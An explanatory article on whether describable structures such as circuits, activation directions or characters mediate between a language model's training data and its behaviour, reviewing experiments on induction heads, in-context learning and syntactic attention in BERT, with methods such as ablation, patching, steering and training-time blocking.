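# Intermediate causal layers between training data and learned model behaviour

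## What it means for something to lie between training data and behaviour

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its *weights*. An automatic procedure called *training* sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones (the *loss*), and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such steps, the network can classify pictures or, if it is a language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, continue a text one fragment at a time.

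Training data changes a model's weights, and the weights produce its behaviour. Some researchers claim that something easier to describe lies between the data and the behaviour, and that the data builds it and the behaviour depends on it. It might be a small mechanism, a direction in the network's internal space, or even a character. An *intermediate causal layer* is a describable structure of this kind inside a model, through which training data affects behaviour. (It is different from the stacked "layers" of a network's architecture.) The claim matters in practice because developers mostly shape models through data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual methods for making a model behave well, such as further training on chosen examples or on human ratings, all change what the model learns from and leave the internal result to the training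 process.

### Inside a language model

A language model cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through the network's stacked layers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write out the step for a single layer, which in simplified form is:

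new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call the running list the *residual stream*. *Attention heads* move information between positions in the text. Each head scores the earlier tokens against the current one and copies information from those that score highly. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the list at each position separately. The numbers computed during this process are called *activations*, and unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, they are recomputed for every prompt. Because the contributions of the heads and MLPs are added together, an experimenter can remove or replace one of them and let the rest of the computation run.

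Single activations seldom make sense alone, since one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*: directions in the space of activations, that is, particular weighted mixtures of many activations, which correspond to a recognisable property of the text. The usual tool for finding them in bulk is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that takes a list of activations *h*, expands it into a much longer list *z* and rebuilds *h* from *z*. Its training minimises

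‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

where *D* is the rebuilding step. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises large entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, so that few features are active at any moment. A person, or another model, then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name. The name is a hypothesis, and sparse autoencoders that start from different random numbers can arrive at different features.

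Training usually comes in stages. *Pretraining* on an enormous body of text gives a language model its general abilities. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as high-quality answers to users' questions. Fine-tuning takes little enough computation that experimenters can repeat it many times with different data, so many of the cleanest tests concern it.

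### The causal graph

The whole path from data to behaviour looks like this:

```
training data ----+
data order -------+
initial weights --+--> final weights --+
optimiser --------+                    +--> activations --> output
                            prompt ----+
```

The initial weights are random numbers, which the programmer fixes by choosing a *seed*. The optimiser is the rule that converts errors into changes to the weights. Data order has its own arrow because examples used late in training tend to affect the model more than those used early. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so it also produces part of its later training data. This adds an arrow over time from the weights back to the data, which the drawing omits.

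The weights are the one undisputed intermediary in the graph, because deployed behaviour depends on the training data only through them. Suppose two companies train on quite different data and, by coincidence, end up with identical weights. Their models will respond identically to every prompt, apart from the random draw by which the software picks among likely next tokens. But this holds for every model, whatever it has learned, and the weights are billions of numbers. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the resulting paradox that a network is a closed, deterministic system whose every operation anyone can trace, yet people cannot use the trace to answer the questions they have, such as whether the model is safe to deploy.

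So the dispute is about coarser structures. One candidate is a *circuit*, a set of connected components, such as attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Another is a direction in activation space, for example one along which activations differ between prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. The coarsest is a character. On this view, training selects a kind of speaker, whose traits then govern answers on subjects the data never covered. Each of these is a drastic summary of the weights, and calling one an intermediate causal layer means claiming, perhaps wrongly, that most of the training data's effect on behaviour passes through it.

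Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that many different settings of a model's weights can reach the same low training loss while computing answers in different ways, and that the resulting models may behave differently on kinds of input absent from training. On their account, structure in the data shapes the course of training, which shapes structure in the model, which determines how the model generalises. They present this as a position, supported mostly by evidence from small models, and concede that how data influences behaviour is still poorly understood.

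### Where the question came from

Research on *training-data attribution* connects the two ends of the graph and passes over the middle. Its classic tool, the influence function, estimates how some measure *M* of a trained model would change if one training example *z* counted slightly more:

influence of *z* on *M* = −∇*M*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which the example pulls the weights, *H* measures how strongly the rest of the data resists that pull, and ∇*M* converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in behaviour. This original estimate performs poorly on real networks, which are rarely at the exact minimum of the loss that the derivation assumes, and later versions use approximations to correct it. Researchers studying how a model's components produce its output adopted *causal mediation* analysis, which statisticians had developed in the 1990s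 and 2000s. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces its spread to a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues, who measured how much of a prompt's effect on a model's output passes through individual neurons and attention heads. Before that, researchers had mostly trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to read properties such as grammatical category from the activations. Probes can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

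Mediation studies of this type take the finished weights as given. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach in *Position*, where they argue for studying training itself. They borrow a phrase from film production, "fix it in post", for the habit of training a model first and patching the result afterwards. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which varied the pictures but left the model unchanged. Biderman and colleagues similarly complain that most research into model internals describes the computation a finished model performs and neglects what caused that computation to develop. They want researchers to be able to predict a property of a model from its training set-up, then to intervene when a run goes wrong, and eventually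 to design training that reliably produces the property.

The paper by Biderman and colleagues contains no new experiments, and the progress it surveys is uneven. It also raises a difficulty for anyone looking for intermediate layers, because the best predictions so far come from *scaling laws*, which forecast a model's final loss from its size and computing budget without reference to its internal structure. An engineer might reply that this is good enough, and that controlling the data requires no account of what happens in between. In one large experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and kept out knowledge that served as a stand-in for dangerous biology, without relying on any circuit or direction. Biderman and colleagues argue that a fitted curve or a working recipe can be as opaque as the model and gives little guidance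 once conditions change. Only experiments can show whether an intermediate layer gives better guidance.

### Mediators and markers

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause acts, so holding it fixed removes some or all of the effect. A *marker* predicts the effect without helping to produce it. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle in place does not prevent the storm.

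Mueller and colleagues give the standard measure for a mediator *z* inside a network. Run the model on an input *x*, with *z* at its natural value *z*₁, and record some output *m*; then run it again with *z* forced to another value *z*₂. The *indirect effect* is the difference:

IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

The "do" means that the experimenter sets *z* to *z*₂ rather than waiting for a case where *z* happens to equal *z*₂. In this formula, the cause is the prompt and the weights never change. When the cause is the training data, the experimenter has to hold the structure fixed while the weights are still changing, which is a different experiment and takes more compute.

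Markers arise easily in trained networks because training on the same data produces many features in the weights at once. Biderman and colleagues give the example of selective neurons, which activate for one class of image and not for others. Later work found that these neurons, which had looked like natural units of explanation, harm the network's performance. Ranadive and colleagues explained in 2023 that this is because the neurons are left over from early training. An observer could identify an image's class from their activity, but the finished network did not need them to perform well.

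### Testing for an intermediate layer

The *upstream link* is the claim that the training data produces the structure. To test it, experimenters vary the data, keep the rest of the set-up the same and look for the structure in each resulting model. It also helps to compare these models with an untrained network, because sparse autoencoders find plausible-looking features even in random weights, and training can't have produced those. Repeating the experiment with several seeds helps rule out results peculiar to one run. Experimenters can also follow a single run through its *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training, to see when the structure appears. Timing is weaker evidence than the effect of changing the data, because many things develop together during training. A direction found at one checkpoint also may not mean the same thing at the next, so experimenters need to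 recheck their method of measurement as the model changes.

How finely one describes the structure matters. According to Biderman and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that mechanisms stay broadly the same across checkpoints and model sizes, while the neurons that take part in them change. A claim about a specific neuron could therefore fail the upstream test even though the claim about the mechanism is right.

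The *downstream link* is the claim that the structure produces the behaviour. *Ablation* tests it by removal: the experimenter sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures what changes. *Activation patching* replaces the output with the component's output on a different prompt, which allows a sharper prediction. The Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one internal unit holds the sum of the first two. Given 1, 3 and 5, the network outputs 9, and the unit should hold 4. Given 4, 5 and 6, it outputs 15, and the unit should hold 9. The experimenter then reruns the first problem with the unit set to the value it had in the second. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14, which was not its output for either problem. One such success is evidence for the hypothesis, and agreement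 across all inputs would establish that the unit plays the hypothesised role.

In *steering*, the experimenter adds a vector *v* to the activations, rather than removing something from them as in ablation. The activations *h* become *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. A common choice of *v* is the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, such as one that shows a trait and one that does not. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the direction of *v* can influence it. However, the added vector can do this by disturbing several features together or by opening a route that the model never takes on its own. Barez and colleagues therefore accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

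All of these interventions need a *random control*, the same operation on a randomly chosen component of equal size. Rough enough interference makes a network worse at most things, so a decline in the behaviour means little if a random ablation causes the same decline. A null result is also ambiguous, because networks often have redundant pathways and another component may take over the function of the one removed. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour, so all-or-nothing results are unlikely.

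In the *blocking test*, experimenters train on the same data while preventing the structure from forming or changing in the usual way, and then check whether the behaviour still appears. They can block the structure by altering the architecture, penalising it in the loss, or controlling which weights a given set of examples may update.

Holding a structure out during training is easily confused with ablating it afterwards, but the two tests can disagree. Suppose ablating a set of heads in a finished model destroys some ability. Barez and colleagues caution that this shows the heads are necessary in that checkpoint, not that their formation caused the ability to develop. If the heads had been unavailable from the start, training might have built the ability out of something else. Conversely, a structure that was essential early in training may later disappear or change function, so ablating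 the finished model may not reveal its earlier role. Ablation tests what the finished model relies on. To identify an intermediate causal layer, we need to know whether the data required the structure to have its effect, and holding the structure out during training tests this.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. A team fine-tunes copies of one model on either good data or bad data (wrong answers in a single subject), then counts bad answers to questions on *other* subjects. It also repeats both runs with a suspected structure blocked during training, and removes the block before testing so that the test reflects what training changed in the weights.

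| Invented figures | Good data | Bad data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
| Structure blocked during training | 2% | 9% | 7 points |

The total effect of the bad data is 30 − 2 = 28 percentage points. With the structure blocked, 9 − 2 = 7 points remain. The other 21 points, three quarters of the effect, pass through the structure.

All four cells are needed. If the block by itself had raised the rate on good data to 6%, the bad data would add only 3 points under the block, and the calculation would attribute 25 points to the structure. Each figure should also be an average over several seeds, since a gap of a few points between two single runs may be due to chance.

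The 21-point drop can be read as mediation only if two further conditions hold. First, a random block of the same size must leave the 30% rate nearly unchanged. If it lowered the rate to 12%, it would account for 18 of the 21 points, leaving only 3 to attribute to the structure. Second, the model must still learn the narrow task it was trained on, which here means giving wrong answers in the one subject. If it doesn't, the block has weakened learning, as stopping the run early would, and fewer bad answers elsewhere would be expected.

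The remaining 7 points are harder to interpret. They may come through a route that doesn't involve the structure, or the block may have leaked. Training may also have built a substitute path in response to the block. Such a path would play no part in an ordinary run, so the structure would normally account for more than 21 points. The team can check for a leak by measuring the structure in the blocked models. To tell a substitute from a route that also operates in ordinary runs, it would have to find the other path and compare it across blocked and ordinary runs.

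## Repeated text, induction heads and in-context learning

One of the most studied circuits in language models continues repeated text. When a sequence A B has occurred earlier in a prompt and A comes up again, the circuit makes the model more likely to output B. Suppose a story has mentioned "Inspector Quill" once and now reaches "Inspector" a second time. Two attention heads in different layers produce the prediction "Quill":

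1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends to the token one place back. At "Quill", it writes into the residual stream that the token before was "Inspector".
2. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the second "Inspector" compares the current token with these records at earlier positions. The record at "Quill" matches, so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Quill" to the current position. This raises the *logit* of "Quill", the number from which the model computes its probability of coming next.

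The induction head depends on the earlier head to add information about the previous word to the entry at "Quill". Without that information, the induction head would have nothing to match.

The circuit works on meaningless sequences too, which gives researchers a way to find it. They feed the model *s* random tokens and then the same tokens again, and calculate for each head a *prefix-matching score*:

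score = average over *i* of the attention from position *s* + *i* to position *i* + 1

Position *s* + *i* holds the second occurrence of token *i*, and position *i* + 1 holds the token that followed the first occurrence. A head that always attends from *s* + *i* to *i* + 1 scores 1. The score measures the matching in step 2 but not the copying in step 3.

*In-context learning* is the use of material in the prompt to do better at a task, with no change to the weights. Researchers measure it in two ways. One is accuracy on prompts that contain a few worked examples ("few-shot" prompts). Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model that answers "Cairo" has picked up the task from two examples. The other needs no task at all and compares the loss late in a long text with the loss near its start:

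in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − mean loss over the first 50 tokens

A negative score means the model predicts better with more preceding text. (Some researchers subtract the loss at token 50 alone, or reverse the sign, and call the result the *token-loss difference*.) Copying can improve this score wherever a text repeats itself, but it cannot produce "Cairo", which does not appear in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) calls tasks like the Cairo one *abstractive* and tasks whose answer appears in the prompt *extractive*.

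In 2022, Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning emerges when the training data contains many rare classes and is "bursty", meaning that items appear in clusters, as Crosbie and Shutova recount in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). Olsson and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads underlie the ability. The heads formed within a short stretch of training, just as the loss fell sharply and the in-context learning score improved. Removing them from small models made the score worse, but removing most other heads made it better. Olsson and colleagues' explanation was that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context, so damage to the general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. The score measures the gap between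 losses early and late in the context, and this gap can widen even as the model's predictions get worse.

Put together, the proposals describe an intermediate causal layer: repetitive data builds induction heads, and induction heads produce in-context learning.

### Tracing a head back to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the upstream link by adapting the influence function. They restricted it to the weights *h* of a single attention head, to estimate how a training example *z* affects that head:

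influence of *z* on the head = −∇ₕ*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*ₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕ*f*

Here *f* measures how well the head performs its function. For an induction head, *f* was the amount that the head added directly to the logit of the correct next token on random sequences with repeats. The other terms have the same meanings as in the ordinary formula but cover only the head's weights, and *H*ₕ is an approximation. A positive result predicts that giving *z* more weight in training would strengthen the head.

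Restricting the calculation to one head makes it computationally feasible but leaves out indirect effects. A text might help an induction head mainly by strengthening the previous-token head that feeds it, and the formula would miss this. Chen and colleagues accept the omission because if they added up influence along the whole path, they could not tell which head a text had acted on.

Chen and colleagues then checked the predictions by retraining four models from Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and settings. The models had 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. For each, they scored every text sample from the period in which the head forms. For the smallest model, they selected the 100,000 most influential of 1,024,000 samples. In some runs they inserted duplicates of the selected samples shortly before the head normally appears. In others they deleted the samples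 by discarding their contribution to the weight updates. In control runs, they duplicated or deleted the same number of random samples. They kept everything else, including the seed and the order of the data, the same as in the original Pythia runs.

Deleting the selected samples suppressed or delayed the induction heads, while deleting random ones had a negligible effect. Duplicating the selected samples made the heads form earlier than duplicating random ones did. Deletion and duplication had the same effects on previous-token heads when the samples were selected for those heads. For induction heads, the most influential texts were highly repetitive: XML files with recurring tags and blocks of characters, LaTeX source, program code, database rows, and junk strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others, so the data seems to build the general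 copying mechanism more than a particular head.

Chen and colleagues found that the selected samples had a larger effect than a stricter set of control samples, matched to them for repeated two- and three-token sequences, subject area and unpredictability. This suggests that repeated word pairs alone don't explain the effect. In another experiment, they had a language model extract about 900 templates from the top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised the four models' induction scores by 10% to 16% at the end of the period. The smallest model's score rose from 0.432 to 0.485.

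This is good evidence that repetitive data affects *when* induction heads form. Chen and colleagues also describe the deleted samples as necessary for the circuit, but their later results support only an effect on timing. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the experimenters deleted or duplicated the samples. They continued to develop even when the experimenters discarded the updates from a random 95% of samples during the formative period. Useful samples were also spread evenly through training rather than clustered around the sudden rise in the heads' scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal for copying accumulates steadily from ordinary text, and that highly repetitive samples each carry more of it. A stronger change to the data may prevent the circuit from forming at all. Şahin and colleagues report that Wang and Murfet could do this in a model of 3 million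 weights by re-weighting tokens.

Chen and colleagues retrained only small models. For two larger models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, they only ranked the samples and inspected the highest-ranked ones, where the repetition looked more abstract, with recurring templates and tables. Even at 160 million weights, the circuit was less tidy. The intervention weakened some heads while others grew stronger, as if a function had moved from one head to another, so a study that tracked a single head could have wrongly concluded that the function was lost.

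### Training data as an instrument

Chen and colleagues also claim to have direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. They measured the retrained models' in-context learning score on Wikipedia text and found that it changed with the induction heads. The score improved sooner when they duplicated the influential samples and worsened when they deleted them. In the lay summary of *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, they describe the circuits as directly responsible for a model's ability to learn new tasks from examples.

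The experiment shows that the data affects the heads and that the data affects the score. It doesn't follow that the heads affect the score:

```
repetitive text ----> induction heads ----> in-context learning
       |                                          ^
       +-----------> other structures ------------+
```

In statistical terms, Chen and colleagues used the data as an *instrument*, something that shifts a suspected cause when nobody can set the cause directly. For instance, to find out whether military service lowers men's later earnings, an economist can compare men selected by a draft lottery with men who weren't. The lottery is random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. But the comparison isolates the effect of service only if the lottery affects earnings solely through service. If some men stayed in college to avoid the draft, part of the difference in earnings would come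 from their education.

With a valid instrument, the size of the effect is a simple ratio:

effect of heads on score = (change in score due to the data) ÷ (change in heads due to the data)

In a hypothetical experiment, extra repetitive text raises the strength of the induction heads by 0.2 and improves the in-context learning score by 0.10. Each unit of head strength therefore appears to add 0.5 to the score. But if 0.06 of the improvement came through other structures that the same text strengthened, the heads contributed only 0.04, and each unit of head strength adds only 0.2. An experimenter who measured only the heads and the score would record the same figures in both cases.

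The data could also act through other routes. XML and database rows reward a model for tracking a format over long distances, which helps it predict late tokens whether or not they are exact copies. Repetitive text could also strengthen previous-token heads, which may serve circuits other than induction. The random controls don't rule out these routes, since random samples lack the repetition that might act through them. Selecting samples for their effect on one head doesn't rule them out either, because the formula leaves out the samples' effects on the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues concede that hidden confounders are possible and that their influence estimate is not a complete mediation analysis.

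To separate the routes, the experimenters could redo the runs with and without extra repetition while preventing every head from attending to the token after an earlier match. Any improvement the extra repetition still brought would have come by another route.

### Removing heads from finished models

Ablation tests the link from induction heads to behaviour without changing the training data. Chen and colleagues removed the target head from their smallest model, which lowered the logit of the correct token on a synthetic copying task. The size of the drop rose and fell with the head's prefix-matching score during training. The claim that induction heads copy is therefore well supported, but it is less clear whether few-shot learning depends on them.

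Crosbie and Shutova ablated heads in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They replaced the outputs of the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by those heads' average outputs, and as a control did the same to random heads in the same layers. In one task, the model saw labelled four-letter sequences and had to label a new one "Foo" if it alternated between two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it was random. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B scored as follows:

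| Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the repetition task | 1% of heads | 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Random heads ablated | 85.9% | 79.7% |
| Induction heads ablated | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Only the induction attention pattern blocked | 65.3% | 58.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. In the bottom row, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier in the prompt. This caused most of the same drop in performance as ablating the heads, so the heads seem to contribute to this task largely by matching and copying. On ordinary language tasks, ablating induction heads removed most of the benefit the models got from the examples.

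*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "name the capital". To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt took each head's average output over prompts for one task and inserted it into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. A head scores highly if this raises the probability of the right answer. They examined 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap at all, and in the others the overlap was only 5 to 15%. The two scores were still correlated. The typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

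The correlation matters because ablating the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell by more than under random ablation, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. When they repeated this but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell only about as much as under random ablation. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

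This weakens the case that few-shot learning depends on induction heads, though the tasks also differ. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over 19 natural-language tasks. The letter-pattern tasks use the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar", which always appear in the prompt, so a head can copy them. Induction heads could be essential for such tasks but matter little for naming capitals.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that the two measures of in-context learning respond to different heads. In models with more than 345 million weights, ablating induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, while the reverse was true for few-shot accuracy. So even if Chen and colleagues are right that induction heads improve the score, the claim about learning new tasks from examples needs separate evidence. In models with fewer than 160 million weights, neither type of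 ablation affected the token-loss difference more than random ablation did. One of these was a version of the 70-million-weight Pythia model, a size that Chen and colleagues also used. The conflict is indirect, because Yin and Steinhardt ablated fully trained models and spared heads of mixed type, while Chen and colleagues looked at the first one or two thousand steps of training. But it leaves the downstream claim without support from ablation at the scale where Chen and colleagues made it.

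A head that contributes little to the finished model may still have mattered earlier in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They conjecture that induction helps models learn the more powerful function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may always have combined induction with other functions, and that their induction scores fell as those functions took up more of their attention. They suggest removing induction heads during training to test which explanation is right.

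### Suppressing copying during training

An early experiment of this type used *clamping*, which fixes chosen activations at set values throughout training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained networks with two layers of attention heads on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labelled characters, then repeated one of them, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them didn't help. The network first guessed between the two labels shown, with 50% accuracy, then improved abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

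Ablating the strongest head in the finished network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and ablating any other head had almost no effect. Singh and colleagues then retrained the network eight times from the same initial weights, each time leaving a different one of the eight second-layer heads on and switching off the other seven throughout training. Every head learned the task on its own, but the sudden improvement came later than when all eight were available. The additional heads therefore sped up learning but weren't necessary for it.

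The clamping experiment intervenes on the structure without changing the data, as a blocking test should. But it always left one head available, and matching and copying were the only way to solve the task, so it cannot show whether a language model needs the circuit to learn other kinds of tasks.

Şahin and colleagues addressed that question in models with a billion weights, in work they first titled *In-Context Learning without Copying*. They trained two models on the same 41.7 billion tokens of text, one of them in the ordinary way. For the other, they left out of the loss every token that a model could have predicted by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what followed it. These made up 31.7% of all tokens. The second model still read them but was not trained to predict them.

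| | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Abstractive tasks, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Abstractive tasks, answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying, and the resulting model repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000. The loss of copying was therefore due to which tokens were left out, not to the smaller amount of training signal. The few heads that still matched prefixes in the modified model mostly no longer promoted the match, and six of the top ten made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

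The modified model could still do abstractive in-context learning. The last two rows of the table give average accuracy over 34 tasks, such as translating words. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct answer often appears among the examples in a standard prompt, and a model can get it right by copying. When Şahin and colleagues excluded examples that shared the correct answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell below the modified model's. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads also developed in the modified model and still contributed to its performance. This counts against the stronger form of the stepping-stone conjecture, which holds that function-vector heads cannot form without an earlier wave of induction heads.

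The experiment also clarifies what the token-loss difference measures. In the ordinary model it improved suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but in the modified model it got worse. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated it using only tokens that copying could not have predicted. On these tokens the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The sudden improvement that researchers had attributed to in-context learning was therefore mostly due to copying. Chen and colleagues used a close variant of this measure, so their result may show little more than that repetitive text teaches models to copy, which lowers the loss on text with repeats. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) is one attempt at a sharper test. It uses prompts on which copying a similar example gives a different answer from applying the rule in the examples.

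Leaving tokens out of the loss changes the training signal, so Şahin and colleagues are also using an instrument, and it had other effects on the model. Loss on held-out text at step 5,000 was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. But such side effects are less of a problem for this result than for Chen and colleagues' result. Chen and colleagues saw the heads and the score move together, which a single unblocked route could explain, whereas Şahin and colleagues saw the heads weaken while abstractive learning held steady. If abstractive learning does depend on strong induction heads, leaving out the tokens must also have improved it in some other way, by about enough to hide the damage. That would be a coincidence, though it is possible, since a model with less pressure to copy may have had more capacity for other things.

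The main comparison also used only one seed, although two further seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends. Accuracy on many of the tasks was low for both models. The block was incomplete, as one head still exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80%, and it may not be possible to prevent this through the loss alone. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when it contained previous-token heads, and patched it into an untrained copy. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads, whose weights were still random, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads thus have a tendency to match prefixes before any training, once they receive previous-token information, and models may learn previous-token heads for other purposes, such as assembling words from fragments.

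Abstractive learning might need only a small amount of matching. To rule this out, an experiment would have to block the attention pattern itself throughout training on natural text, and none of these experiments did.

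## Syntactic attention in BERT and the learning of grammar

Leaving tokens out of the loss, as Şahin and colleagues did, discourages an attention pattern only indirectly. Experimenters can also penalise the pattern itself throughout training on natural text. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this to study how BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns grammar. (The first author is Angelica Chen, not the Chen of *Mechanistic Data Attribution*.)

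BERT is a *masked* language model, which means it reads a whole passage with some tokens hidden, here 15% of them, and predicts the hidden ones from the text on both sides. Its heads can therefore attend forwards as well as backwards, unlike those in Pythia and similar models, which predict each token from the tokens before it.

Some of these heads follow grammatical links. In "The tired nurse opened the window", "nurse" is the subject of "opened", "window" is its object, and "tired" modifies "nurse". Grammarians draw such links as a tree, in which each word except the main verb attaches to one *parent*. One head may connect verbs with their objects and another may connect adjectives with their nouns. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation *syntactic attention structure*. They measure it in three steps:

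1. For each word, a head's guess at the parent is the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction.
2. For each type of grammatical link, they keep the head whose guesses are most accurate.
3. The final score is the share of words whose parent the selected heads identify, in newspaper articles with known grammatical structure.

They measure grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. The two sentences in a pair differ slightly and only one is acceptable, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". For each sentence, they hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities that BERT assigns to the hidden tokens. BERT is correct if the acceptable sentence gets the higher total, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

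### Structure first, then grammar

About 20,000 steps into training, the attention score jumped and the loss fell steeply. The attention score then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply. These changes happened in the same order in all three runs, which used different seeds.

This timing fits the hypothesis that syntactic attention produces grammatical ability, but a comparison of 25 finished BERT models with different random seeds did not support it. Models with higher attention scores had neither better grammar nor lower loss. The models may have varied too little for an effect to show, or more syntactic attention may bring no benefit above some threshold.

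Chen and colleagues did not vary the training text, so their study does not test the upstream link. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, studied the role of the data in small next-token prediction models. They sorted BLiMP pairs by whether the key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. On five types of grammatical contrast, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier for phrases in the training text than for the others. Attention from the critical word to the relevant context also became concentrated in a few heads. But they changed neither the text nor the heads, so their results don't establish that exposure caused this concentration or that the heads improved the models' grammar.

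### Penalising the pattern during training

To intervene on the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × sum of *γ*(*i*, *j*) over all grammatically linked words *i* and *j*

Here *γ*(*i*, *j*) is the highest attention that any head pays from *i* to *j*, plus the highest that any head pays from *j* to *i*. A positive *λ* penalises this attention and a negative *λ* rewards it. Parsing software identified the links in the training text. The results below are averages over three seeds:

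| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jump in the attention score and left the model worse at grammar. At step 300,000, the suppressed model beat guessing by 12 percentage points, compared with 25 for the ordinary model. The exact size of this 13-point gap is uncertain because each average has a standard error of 5 points.

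The penalty seems to have harmed mainly BERT's grammar, rather than making the model worse at everything. In the table, the suppressed model at step 300,000 had about the same loss (1.76) as the ordinary model at step 100,000 (1.77), but its BLiMP accuracy was 12 points lower. Its average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, had also nearly caught up with the ordinary model's, at 0.73 compared with 0.74.

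The penalty may have removed more than syntactic attention. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed model paid less attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues report no control run that penalised attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked, and they accept that the true cause may be a pattern closely associated with syntactic attention.

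The paper describes the structure as necessary for grammatical ability to develop, but that claim is too strong because the penalised model still scores 62%. The paper also says that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the necessary information. The model may also have kept part of the original structure, because the penalty applies to the strongest attention link between two words and the same information could be spread over several weaker links.

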